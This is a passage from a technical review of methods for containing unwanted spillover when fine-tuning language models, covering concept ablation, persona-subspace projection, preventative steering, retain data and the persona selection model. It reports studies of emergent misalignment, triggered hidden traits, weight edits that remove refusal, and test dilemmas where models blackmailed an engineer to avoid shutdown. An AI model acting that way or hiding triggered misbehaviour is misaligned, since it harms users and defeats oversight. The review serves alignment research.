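Mistakenly including examples with the unwanted trait in the clean set increased leakage substantially, but mistakenly giving clean examples the inoculation prompt hardly changed it. Developers should therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

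Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not test this with steering vectors. The equivalent would be to leave the vector out on the clean examples, so that the model learns the wanted behaviour unsteered, as it will be in use. That might preserve more of the wanted change at high coefficients, at least in supervised fine-tuning. Preventative steering has failed in reinforcement learning, as a later section describes.

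## Removing a trait direction during training

Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning can also stop a model from learning the trait, but it removes the direction instead. Throughout training, the developer sets the activations' component along the direction to zero, so the model has to fit the examples without it. After training, the model runs without this ablation.

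### Concept ablation fine-tuning

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the data in the ordinary way.
2. Look for directions that might explain what the copy learned, either by applying principal component analysis to the difference in activations between the copy and the original, or by using a sparse autoencoder.
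3. Read the text on which each direction is strongest, and keep the directions that stand for an unwanted concept. For models trained on insecure code, some of them respond to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, deleting the chosen directions from the activations at every step.

For a single direction *v* of length 1, the deletion is:

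*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Removing the trait direction *v* from a layer's activations during training prevents later layers from learning to use it. The training gradient passes back through the same operation and also loses its component along *v*, so earlier layers get no signal to produce more or less of it.

With the trait direction removed, training on insecure code produced 18 times less emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times less in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. For Qwen, the drop is probably a few percentage points, because Betley and colleagues found that this model gave misaligned answers only 4.7% of the time. Weaker learning does not explain the reduction, since models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding.

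The method also worked when the training data fit two rules equally well and so could not show the model which one to follow. In one task, the model chose a pronoun to complete a sentence, and in every training example the grammatically correct pronoun also matched the gender stereotype of a profession. Deleting directions for gender and profession made the model more accurate on test sentences where the correct pronoun contradicted the stereotype. Across tasks of this type, accuracy rose in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. The method failed when both rules were about grammar, because the researchers could not find separate directions for them.

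This method requires training the bad copy and interpreting the directions by hand. Deleting a concept also doesn't determine what the model learns in its place. For emergent misalignment, kh4dien and colleagues expect that adding examples of good behaviour would work better, and recommend their method for cases where such examples are unavailable.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version that deletes one persona direction, extracted from a model's misaligned and aligned answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-32 LoRA, deleting this direction lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while deleting a random direction lowered it to 4.4%. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time with the persona direction deleted and 10.4% with the random one deleted. They report about 28% for ordinary fine-tuning, apparently on the same measure, so deleting any direction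 may have weakened the model's learning of the insecure coding task. Each figure comes from one training run.

### Why adding and deleting can both work

A commenter on the forum post that introduced concept ablation pointed out that it is odd for adding a direction and deleting it to have the same result. Chen and colleagues had already suggested an explanation in their paper on persona vectors. The original model's activations have a negative component along the evil and sycophancy directions, so setting that component to zero raises it. If the component starts at −5, deleting it is the same as adding 5, so the deletion acts as preventative steering.

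Casademunt replied that this could be only part of the explanation, because deletion changes both the activations and the gradients. Her group tested each change separately on the same two models. They also replaced the deletion with a constant vector, using the average component along the deleted directions. On average, deletion adds the negative of this component.

| Change during training | One model | The other model |
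|---|---|---|
| Activations only | Nearly as good as full deletion | No protection |
| Gradients only | Did not work | Most of the protection |
| Constant vector that protected | Negative of the average | Positive of the average |

In the first column, deletion seems to move the activations towards misalignment, so it works as preventative steering. In the second, deletion seems to move them away from misalignment, which should make the misalignment worse, and the protection comes from blocking the gradients. The constant vectors gave nearly the full effect only when they were 3 to 5 times as long as the average component, so they do not match deletion exactly. Casademunt could not explain why blocking gradients worked in only one model. She suggested that in the other, later layers could learn to respond more strongly to the direction, or the model could find other misaligned directions.

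The simplified model in the previous section predicts that subtracting a trait's direction during training will strengthen the trait. Drake and Eberstadt found this when they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. Steering away from the persona direction raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs, while random vectors of the same length left it at 15.5% to 19.4%. Subtraction lowers the activations by a fixed amount however low they already are, and gradient updates can still push them back up.

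Before deleting a direction, a developer can measure the original model's average component along it on the training data. If the average is negative, deletion will push the model towards the trait during training, which should help. If it is positive, the protection has to come from the blocked gradients, which is less reliable. Setting the component to its average instead of zero would remove most of this accidental steering while still preventing the model from using differences along the direction, which is the aim when the concept is a misleading cue.

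### Extracting a persona subspace before fine-tuning

Concept ablation needs a copy that has already learned the bad behaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the directions in an untouched model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It then reads its own answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a writer who gives dangerously reckless guidance, and once after a prompt describing a carefully cautious one.
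3. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one. The words are identical, so the difference reflects what the prompt said about the writer.
4. Nadaf repeats this for 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) and, for each subject, keeps the four directions that account for most of the differences.

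These four directions span a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means that two subspaces coincide, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. The part they share overlapped by 0.18 with directions for style contrasts such as formal and casual, so it is mostly distinct from writing style.

For the training experiments, Nadaf extracted a separate four-dimensional subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48, and saved them before any fine-tuning. Nadaf then trained the model on risky financial advice with LoRA, projecting the subspaces out of the activations at every token, and removed the projection before testing. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and how often the model still gave the kind of bad advice it was trained to give:

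| Training | Broad misalignment | Bad advice on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace projected out of activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of equal rank projected out | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Ordinary LoRA on output matrices only | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| The same, with no weight updates along the persona subspace | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| The same, with weight updates only along the persona subspace | 11.5% | 50.7% |

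The 0.0% figure is based on 2,100 answers from three training runs. When Nadaf doubled the length of training, misalignment was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. With the projection, it was also zero when the training data were about extreme sports. The persona subspace overlaps considerably with the model's general assistant direction, but removing that overlap first did not change the result.

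The subspace can also cause misalignment. Adding its main direction to the untouched model's activations raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers over the same range of strengths.

The random subspace is a slightly weak control for the projection. It has the same number of dimensions, but activations probably vary much less along it, so deleting it removes less of what the model uses. Nadaf did not run a control matched for this variation.

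### Prevention without a target effect

The projection prevented all of the spillover and all of the target effect. On both measures in the table, the trained model did no better than one without the training, so the result is more useful as evidence about causes than as a way to contain an edit.

It is also unclear what the projection removed. Nadaf measured bad financial advice on the same alignment scale as general misalignment, so anything that makes all answers more aligned lowers both. The model may have lost only a misaligned persona, or the ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf did not test whether the projected model could still play villains or whether it kept its general abilities.

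The narrow behaviour is easier to keep in the code experiments because a model can write insecure code without taking on a reckless persona. Giving reckless financial advice is probably part of that persona. A developer who trains for warmth while deleting a flattery direction could have the same trouble keeping the warmth if it depends partly on that direction.

Even with bad advice, it may be possible to keep the narrow behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on selected features, described earlier, prevented most broad misalignment and barely weakened the narrow task, but misalignment came back with longer training. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, so the model had learned another way to produce it at or before that layer. With Nadaf's projection, misalignment did not return over two epochs. No study has compared the two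 methods on the same model.

### Constraining activations and constraining gradients

For the last two rows of the table, Nadaf constrained the weight updates instead. In LoRA's update *BA*, the columns of *B* set the directions in which a matrix can change its output. At each step, Nadaf removed the part of *B*'s gradient that lay in the persona subspace, to stop the trained matrices from learning to write along it. Misalignment was the same as without the constraint.

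A likely reason is that a matrix can write in another direction that later layers convert into the persona direction, much as a steering vector perpendicular to a protected trait's direction can still change that trait. Projecting the subspace out of the activations removes their component in it, whichever layer produced it. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so each can be compared only with its own control.

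Blocking the gradient as it passes back through the activations differs from filtering the weight updates, and it has had mixed results. It protected one of the two models in Casademunt's test. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, deleting the gradient's component along the evil direction barely lowered the evil score.

Nadaf also prevented training from changing the weights along the eight directions in which three published misaligned models had changed most during fine-tuning. This lowered judged misalignment only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also made the model much less inclined to write in the voice of a bad character when prompted to, which a random constraint did not do.

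### Editing the weights after training

Nadaf tried three ways of deleting the persona from the finished weights after normal training, as an alternative to projection during training. Nadaf then measured how strongly each edited model preferred prewritten misaligned answers to aligned ones.

One edit started with a direction for being a misaligned assistant, subtracted the part shared with the ability to portray bad characters, and removed the rest from the weights. It reduced the ability to portray bad characters more than the preference for misaligned answers, though the difference could be chance. Another edit, applied to three published misaligned models, deleted the part of their weight change that lay in the persona subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce misalignment in any of the models.

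The remaining edit projected the subspace out of six output matrices. Nadaf then steered the edited model along the persona direction to see how easily misalignment returned. Misalignment appeared at the same steering strength as in the unedited model and rose about 20% more steeply. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to remove.

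These failures are weaker evidence about timing than they seem. The second edit changed models that were already misaligned, but the other two changed the original model. All three edits took directions found in the activations and removed them directly from what the weights write. Nadaf never tried removing the eight weight directions after training. The tests also didn't use generated answers.

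In a cleaner comparison, projecting the activations during training reduced misalignment to zero. Applying the same projection to a finished misaligned model while it wrote its answers reduced misalignment only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The subspace therefore seems necessary for the trait to form, but the trained model can also express the trait without it. All of Nadaf's results come from one 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, so the gap could differ for other models or fine-tuning methods.

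Weight edits after training can remove some dispositions. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, reduced refusal in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream. With *d* as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the full version of the edit is:

*W′* = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. The edits that produced this drop covered many layers, while two of Nadaf's edits covered only three, so the other layers could still write along the same directions.

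Such an edit may not survive further training. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on general instruction data in which only about 0.1% of examples were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. Reinforcement learning on different data left the rate at 7%. On average, fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the models had learned to refuse in another way. A developer should therefore make such an edit after the last round of fine-tuning. If anyone trains the model again, the developer has to repeat the behavioural tests, because the weights can still look edited after the trait has returned.

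## Five training-time defences compared on the same tasks

The studies of training-time defences used different models, data and judges, so comparing their figures can't show which defence contains an edit best. Kaczér and colleagues compared five defences on the same tasks: a KL penalty, a penalty on changes in activations, preventative steering, inoculation prompting and retain data interleaved with the training examples. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models through an API. A customer may unintentionally make a model broadly misaligned with the data they upload, and the company wants to prevent this without impairing the training the customer asked for.

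### The tasks and settings

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets that each teach a narrow bad habit. They trained on one dataset at a time, using 5,400 examples and rank-32 LoRA. One dataset is Betley and colleagues' insecure code. The other three contain subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote in reply to innocent questions.

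The target effect is the share of misaligned answers to 30 held-out questions from the training subject. Spillover is the share of misaligned answers to the eight standard general questions, each asked in three formats. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by the usual rule, with a minimum coherence score of 50.

The settings were:

- **KL penalty:** a weight of 0.1, applied to the training examples themselves.
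- **Activation penalty (LDIFS):** a weight of 1.0.
- **Preventative steering:** an evil vector with a coefficient of 5.
- **Inoculation prompting:** the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant" during training.
- **Retain data:** extra examples equal to 5% of the training set.

LDIFS comes from work on image models. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, became worse at recognising things outside its fine-tuning task. After training on satellite images, for example, it was worse at telling apart cars or traffic signs. Keeping the activations close to the original model's reduced this forgetting more than keeping the weights close did. Preserving only the last layer's activations was not enough, so the penalty covers several layers.

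### Choosing retain data by the gap in loss

The simplest version of interleaving takes a random sample from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a general instruction dataset. Kaczér and colleagues also tried to pick the examples that best counteract misalignment:

1. Fine-tune several misaligned models on bad data other than the data to be defended against.
2. For each candidate example, compute the average loss per token of the answer under the original model (*L*₀) and under each misaligned model. Average the misaligned models' losses to get *L*ₘ.
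3. Score the example by the relative gap, (*L*ₘ − *L*₀) / (*L*₀ + *ε*).
4. Add the highest-scoring examples to the training set.

A high score means that the misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the original model does, so training on that answer penalises any move towards misalignment. The constant *ε* keeps very predictable answers from dominating the ranking. For example, one answer might have a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned models, while another, perhaps a very short one, has losses of 0.05 and 0.15. Their scores are 0.5 and 2.0 without *ε*, but 0.42 and 0.40 with *ε* = 0.2.

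Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, because misaligned models often comply where the original model would refuse. Adding them made the trained model's answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words. This filter turned out to matter more than the ranking. The table gives the share of spillover removed, averaged over the four datasets:

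| Retain data, 5% | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87% | 82% |
| Selected by loss gap | 88% | 70% |
| Selected by loss gap, refusals removed | 94% | 87% |

Selection adds little computation. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for 100 fine-tuning runs that could all use the result.

### Spillover removed and target effect kept

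After ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 19.75% of general questions and 51.73% of medical ones. With preventative steering, these rates were 0.17% and 29.67%. The two measures of containment are then:

spillover removed = 1 − 0.17 / 19.75 = 99%

target effect kept = 29.67 / 51.73 = 57%

The same calculation for the other defences, with "selected" meaning selected by loss gap with refusals removed, gives:

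| Training on medical advice | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions | Spillover removed | Target effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.75% | 51.73% | – | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.17% | 29.67% | 99% | 57% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% | 92% | 69% |
| Selected retain data | 1.48% | 52.35% | 93% | 101% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 52.47% | 51% | 101% |
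| LDIFS | 20.21% | 51.27% | −2% | 99% |

Selected retain data did best overall on medical advice, and the other three datasets mostly agree. Each cell below gives the spillover removed, then the target effect kept:

| Defence | Code | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | 98%, 99% | 96%, 17% | 93%, 37% |
| KL penalty | 91%, 50% | 91%, 38% | 92%, 39% |
| Selected retain data | 93%, 102% | 97%, 96% | 95%, 108% |
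| Inoculation prompting | 52%, 103% | 35%, 79% | 32%, 87% |
| LDIFS | 9%, 103% | −6%, 97% | 7%, 105% |

Preventative steering, the KL penalty and inoculation prompting all did better on medical advice than on legal and security advice. In the legal and security tasks, preventative steering and the KL penalty kept much less of the target effect, and inoculation prompting removed only about a third of the spillover. The code column is the least informative, because ordinary training on insecure code made only 4% of general answers misaligned.

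LDIFS had little effect, but this is weak evidence against penalising activations. Varying the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1.0 made almost no difference, so even the largest weight was probably too small to restrain training. Kaczér and colleagues did not try larger weights.

The measured target effect also depends on how the judge's scores are combined. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, and the judge marked 32% of the medical answers as incoherent after ordinary fine-tuning. It may have treated bad advice itself as incoherent, since it marked 44% of answers to security questions as incoherent for the model trained on bad advice, but almost none for a model trained on good security advice. Among coherent medical answers, preventative steering kept 40% of the target effect, the KL penalty 49%, inoculation prompting 83% and selected retain data 101%. The ranking of the first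 three defences is unchanged, but inoculation prompting now appears to reduce the target effect.

### How much depends on strength and model size

A single setting for each defence doesn't show its full trade-off between removing spillover and keeping the target effect. With a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 5, preventative steering removed 93% of the medical spillover and kept 96% of the target effect, nearly as good as selected retain data. On legal advice, the same coefficient removed only 71% of the spillover and kept 48% of the target effect. Lowering the KL weight to 0.03 removed 87% of the code spillover and kept 97% of the target effect, but it removed only 27% of the legal spillover. Selected retain data was less sensitive to its setting. In the 7B model, raising the amount from 5% to 50% removed more spillover on all four datasets and kept 99% to 105% of the target effect.

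Kaczér and colleagues chose the settings on the 7B model and reused them on the 32B model, where the results were different. Preventative steering kept only 5% of the medical target effect, 3% of the legal one and 8% of the security one, so it almost stopped the model from learning the advice. Inoculation prompting contained spillover better, removing 84% of the medical spillover and keeping 69% of the target effect. Selected retain data removed 78% of the medical spillover at 5% of the training set and 97% at 20%, and kept just over 90% of the target effect both times. A larger model may need more retain data and a weaker steering vector.

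Most of these scores come from one training run each. The KL penalty of 0.1 on legal advice appears twice in the paper, with spillover of 2.21% and 2.96%, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Differences of a few points between defences therefore mean little, but the much larger gaps in target effect are harder to explain by chance. Kaczér and colleagues chose the settings using the same general questions they reported results on, which probably makes every defence look slightly better than it would on new questions. When they repeated part of the judging with GPT-4o, the scores shifted but the ranking of the defences held.

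### The cost in coherence

Models trained with retain data gave more incoherent answers than models trained with the KL penalty or preventative steering. The table shows the share of incoherent answers to general questions, averaged over the four datasets. It includes a variant in which the original model wrote the answers to randomly chosen WildGuardMix prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
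|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Preventative steering | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Random retain data, 5% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Random retain data, 50% | 26.4% | 7.1% |
| Selected retain data, 5% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Selected retain data, 50% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| The model's own answers, 5% | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| The model's own answers, 50% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

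Kaczér and colleagues conclude that their selection method keeps coherence stable however much data the developer adds. That holds for the 7B model, where a large random sample clearly reduced coherence. But in the 32B model, selected data produced slightly more incoherent answers than random data.

The model's own answers look like the better choice for the larger model. When they made up 50% of the training set, they removed at least 97% of the spillover on every dataset, kept 81% to 101% of the target effect and left almost no incoherent answers. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when the protected text is its own. Generating the answers takes extra computation, but the developer doesn't need misaligned models to select them.

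### Learning harmless tasks

A defence that a company applies to every customer must also let models learn ordinary tasks. Kaczér and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The first task was simplifying arithmetic expressions whose operators had new meanings. In one version, "+" meant multiply and "×" meant add, so 4 + 2 equalled 8. In the hardest version, all four operators changed. The model had to give answers that were wrong under the operators' usual meanings, which the original model followed.

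For a more realistic task, they used questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in training data. Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 school maths problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a set format. The table gives accuracy on each task. The arithmetic figures are averages over the three versions with changed operators, and the maths figures are averages over three training runs.

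| Training | Redefined operators | Faroese questions | Maths by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary training | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 34.0% | 39.5% | – |
| Preventative steering | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Random retain data, 5% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
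| Selected retain data, 5% | 35.7% | 40.3% | – |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the new operators at all. Some interference was expected, since the penalty covers the same examples that teach the task, but not this much. By the formula given earlier, a weight of 0.1 should still let the model give a new answer about 91% of the time. The penalty was probably stronger than its weight suggests, perhaps because the code sums it over tokens but averages the task loss.

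The same penalty did no harm in Faroese. The answers there are phrases from the passage, so the original model may already have assigned them fairly high probability. Developers should therefore be most careful with a KL penalty on the training data when the edit contradicts what the model would normally say, as many trait edits do.

Preventative steering improved the Faroese scores. The improvement held over five training runs, with an average score of 48.9% compared with 40.7% for ordinary training. Kaczér and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting.

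The same method failed in reinforcement learning. Accuracy stayed at its starting 66% with a coefficient of 1 and fell to 38% with a coefficient of 5, while ordinary training raised it to 91%. These gaps are larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 10 points. The method probably failed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already produces. If the vector makes those answers worse, few earn a reward and the model has little to learn from. The test measured only learning, so it gives no evidence on how well any defence prevents spillover in reinforcement learning.

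### When keeping the narrow behaviour is a drawback

Kaczér and colleagues rate a defence higher if the narrow bad habit survives. This is the right criterion if the habit stands in for an edit that somebody wants. For example, a developer who trains for warmth wants to keep all of the warmth and lose the flattery. Selected retain data is clearly the best of the five defences by this criterion.

The criterion is wrong if the narrow behaviour is itself the problem. With selected retain data, the 7B model still gave bad advice on 52% of medical questions but seemed almost normal on general ones. A company that checked only the general questions would pass this model and let it advise patients. With preventative steering and the KL penalty, the rates of bad advice were 30% and 36%, which are still far too high. The company would do better to find and remove the bad examples, because none of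 these defences is meant to make harmful training data safe.

The tests are also harder on the defences than most trait edits would be. Ustaomeroglu and Qu point out that the wanted behaviour in such experiments is itself misaligned, so it conflicts with suppressing misalignment. Preventative steering, for example, kept nearly all of the insecure coding in the 7B model and did not hinder supervised learning of arithmetic or Faroese, but it weakened the bad advice, which probably depends more on the evil direction. For a harmless trait, how much is lost should depend on how much the trait overlaps with the steering vector.

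Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their penalty on selected features with other defences. They varied the strength of each method and plotted the spillover removed against the target effect kept, which is fairer than comparing single settings. Their penalty gave a better trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation prompting, steering after training and a KL penalty. They did not test interleaved retain data, so neither study compares the two best-performing methods.

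### Misalignment that retain data can hide

*Conditional misalignment* shows that general questions can miss much of a model's misalignment. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

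Kaczér and colleagues' retain data could have a similar effect. They report a single average over the three formats of each general question, which would hide a difference between formats. Their general questions also did not include variants about medicine, law or security.

Retain data can even strengthen a hidden trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on these plus 100,000 lists written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name, answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none otherwise. Training for longer on the original lists alone didn't have this effect.

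The proposed explanation for the effect uses a simple regression model. In the first dataset, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model can learn to link the trait to either, and it tends to link it to the task. Examples of the same task without the name or the trait rule out the task as the cause, leaving the name. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect.

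The risk of misalignment depends on how closely the retain data resemble the trait examples. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an inoculation prompt on answers that cheat on simple tasks, then measured misalignment with the prompt present again at test time. The rate was 6.7% after training on the cheating examples alone. When these made up a fifth of the data, the rate was 15.7% if the rest were the model's own answers to similar tasks, 9.7% if the rest were general instructions, and 6.0% if the rest were maths problems.

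The random and selected examples in Kaczér and colleagues' study are general instructions, which had a weaker effect in this test, and they make up a much smaller share of the mixture. Still, a developer should look for any feature, such as a template, a system prompt or a subject, that all the trait examples share and the retain data lack, and test the finished model with that feature present. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such features before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

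## Whether a single trait should be isolated

The techniques described so far treat every unintended change as harmful. That is reasonable for goblins, but some unintended changes are improvements, and some traits may not work properly without related traits. Before choosing a technique, a developer has to decide which changes are worth preventing.

### The case for isolation

An isolated edit is easier to check. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, so a developer who ships an edit that isn't isolated should repeat nearly every behavioural test. Complaints are also harder to trace to a particular edit when several edits each change dozens of behaviours. OpenAI had to audit its training data to link its models' mentions of goblins to one personality setting.

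Isolation also makes separate user controls possible. Pan and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether to invest in nuclear energy. An economist wants construction costs weighed against the time it takes to cut emissions, an environmental justice advocate wants to know which communities would live near the plants, and someone concerned with future generations wants to discuss the waste. Setting one value to 0.7 and another to 0.3 is useful only if the two controls have different effects, rather than both just making the answer more opinionated.

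The strongest argument for isolating a single trait is that an edit can also introduce harmful traits, such as flattery alongside warmth, or broad misalignment alongside insecure code. Even beneficial spillover is unreliable. In Tang and colleagues' tests, steering against hallucination during training greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests, but this effect was unintended, and a different dataset or vector might not reproduce it.

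### Traits that share structure

Some evidence suggests that traits are not separate inside the model, which is an argument against trying to isolate one. Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which several of the studies above use, arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (2026) extracted directions for 20 of these values and found that the cosines between them correlated positively with the relationships the theory predicts. This evidence is modest, because a manual audit of 100 of the study's generated examples found that leakage between values was one of the main faults, and that leakage could itself make the directions overlap. Cosines also predict the effects of steering poorly.

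*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) tested behaviour using sixteen pairs of values that can conflict. For each pair, the researchers built a steering direction from the other fifteen and used it to shift how Qwen2.5-7B resolved the omitted conflict. Steering one way favoured the value that a written constitution ranks higher, and steering the other way favoured the competing value, though strong steering made the text less coherent. Since the direction came from other conflicts, the model's priorities must have something in common. The result covers one small model at one layer, but it suggests that editing one priority will often move others. It is also consistent with the loss of steering effect that Bhandari and colleagues saw when they made personality directions strictly perpendicular.

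What counts as a single trait also depends on the level of description. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered a broad value through the narrower values that make it up, and the result roughly matched steering the broad value directly. Chen and colleagues broke down the "evil" persona vector into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A developer who isolates "evil" is therefore still changing several features at once.

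### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why changing one trait tends to change others. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from books, websites and other sources, and in doing so learns to simulate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this view, training on an example answer makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give it.

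Someone who slips a security hole into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious than a competent, ethical programmer, so training on such code also brings in other traits of malicious people. Writing insecure code on request shows only a willingness to follow instructions, which fits Betley and colleagues' finding that this version of the data did not cause broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The same reasoning covers side effects that no list of personality traits would have included. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

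If this account is right, examples that show a trait without the traits that usually accompany it describe an unusual character. The model then has to learn an exception, which makes the trait harder to isolate. That would help explain why Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a model giving bad advice only about medicine was harder to maintain than one that was bad in general.

The account also suggests an easy way to contain spillover, which is to choose training examples that imply an acceptable character. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. Training it to say it doesn't know what the prompt says would work, but because that answer is a lie, the training should also make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to say it can't share the prompt protects the same information without a lie. Similarly, training a model to deny having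 emotions might produce a character that hides them. Marks and colleagues present these as predictions and report no experiments that test them.

They are also unsure how complete the model is. In one example, a developer trains a language model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The language model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character is lying, but the system still misleads its users. An edit confined to one context might work through a similar switch, and interviewing the default character would not reveal it.

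A character's traits can also affect text that the model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences affected how Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message. In the unfinished message, a coin flip decided between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. The model completed the sentence with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pre-trained version typically gave the two outcomes about even odds.

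### When spillover is the aim

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a case in which Anthropic wanted training in one setting to change behaviour in another. Earlier research had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving would serve their goals, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different datasets:

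| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid misbehaving | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, without taking actions or using tools. Training on this data still worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate, broader audit, where training on the dilemmas resembling the test had not reduced misalignment.

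The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so advice alone has little effect.

As in harmful spillover, training in one context changed behaviour in another. Several of the containment techniques would have worked against this change. A KL penalty tying the model's behaviour in those dilemmas to that of a frozen copy would have pulled it back towards the copy's 22%.

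### Traits that should hold everywhere

Traits such as honesty and refusing to blackmail people should spread beyond the setting where the model learns them. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved largely because its alignment training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, and the good behaviour did not carry over to other settings. The good behaviour was also partly tied to the name Claude, since on one test Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

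One remedy is to vary features of the training data that should not affect the behaviour. Researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety training, though the tasks never required the tools. Scores on the dilemmas then improved somewhat faster, probably because the variation makes it harder for the model to tie the behaviour to those features.

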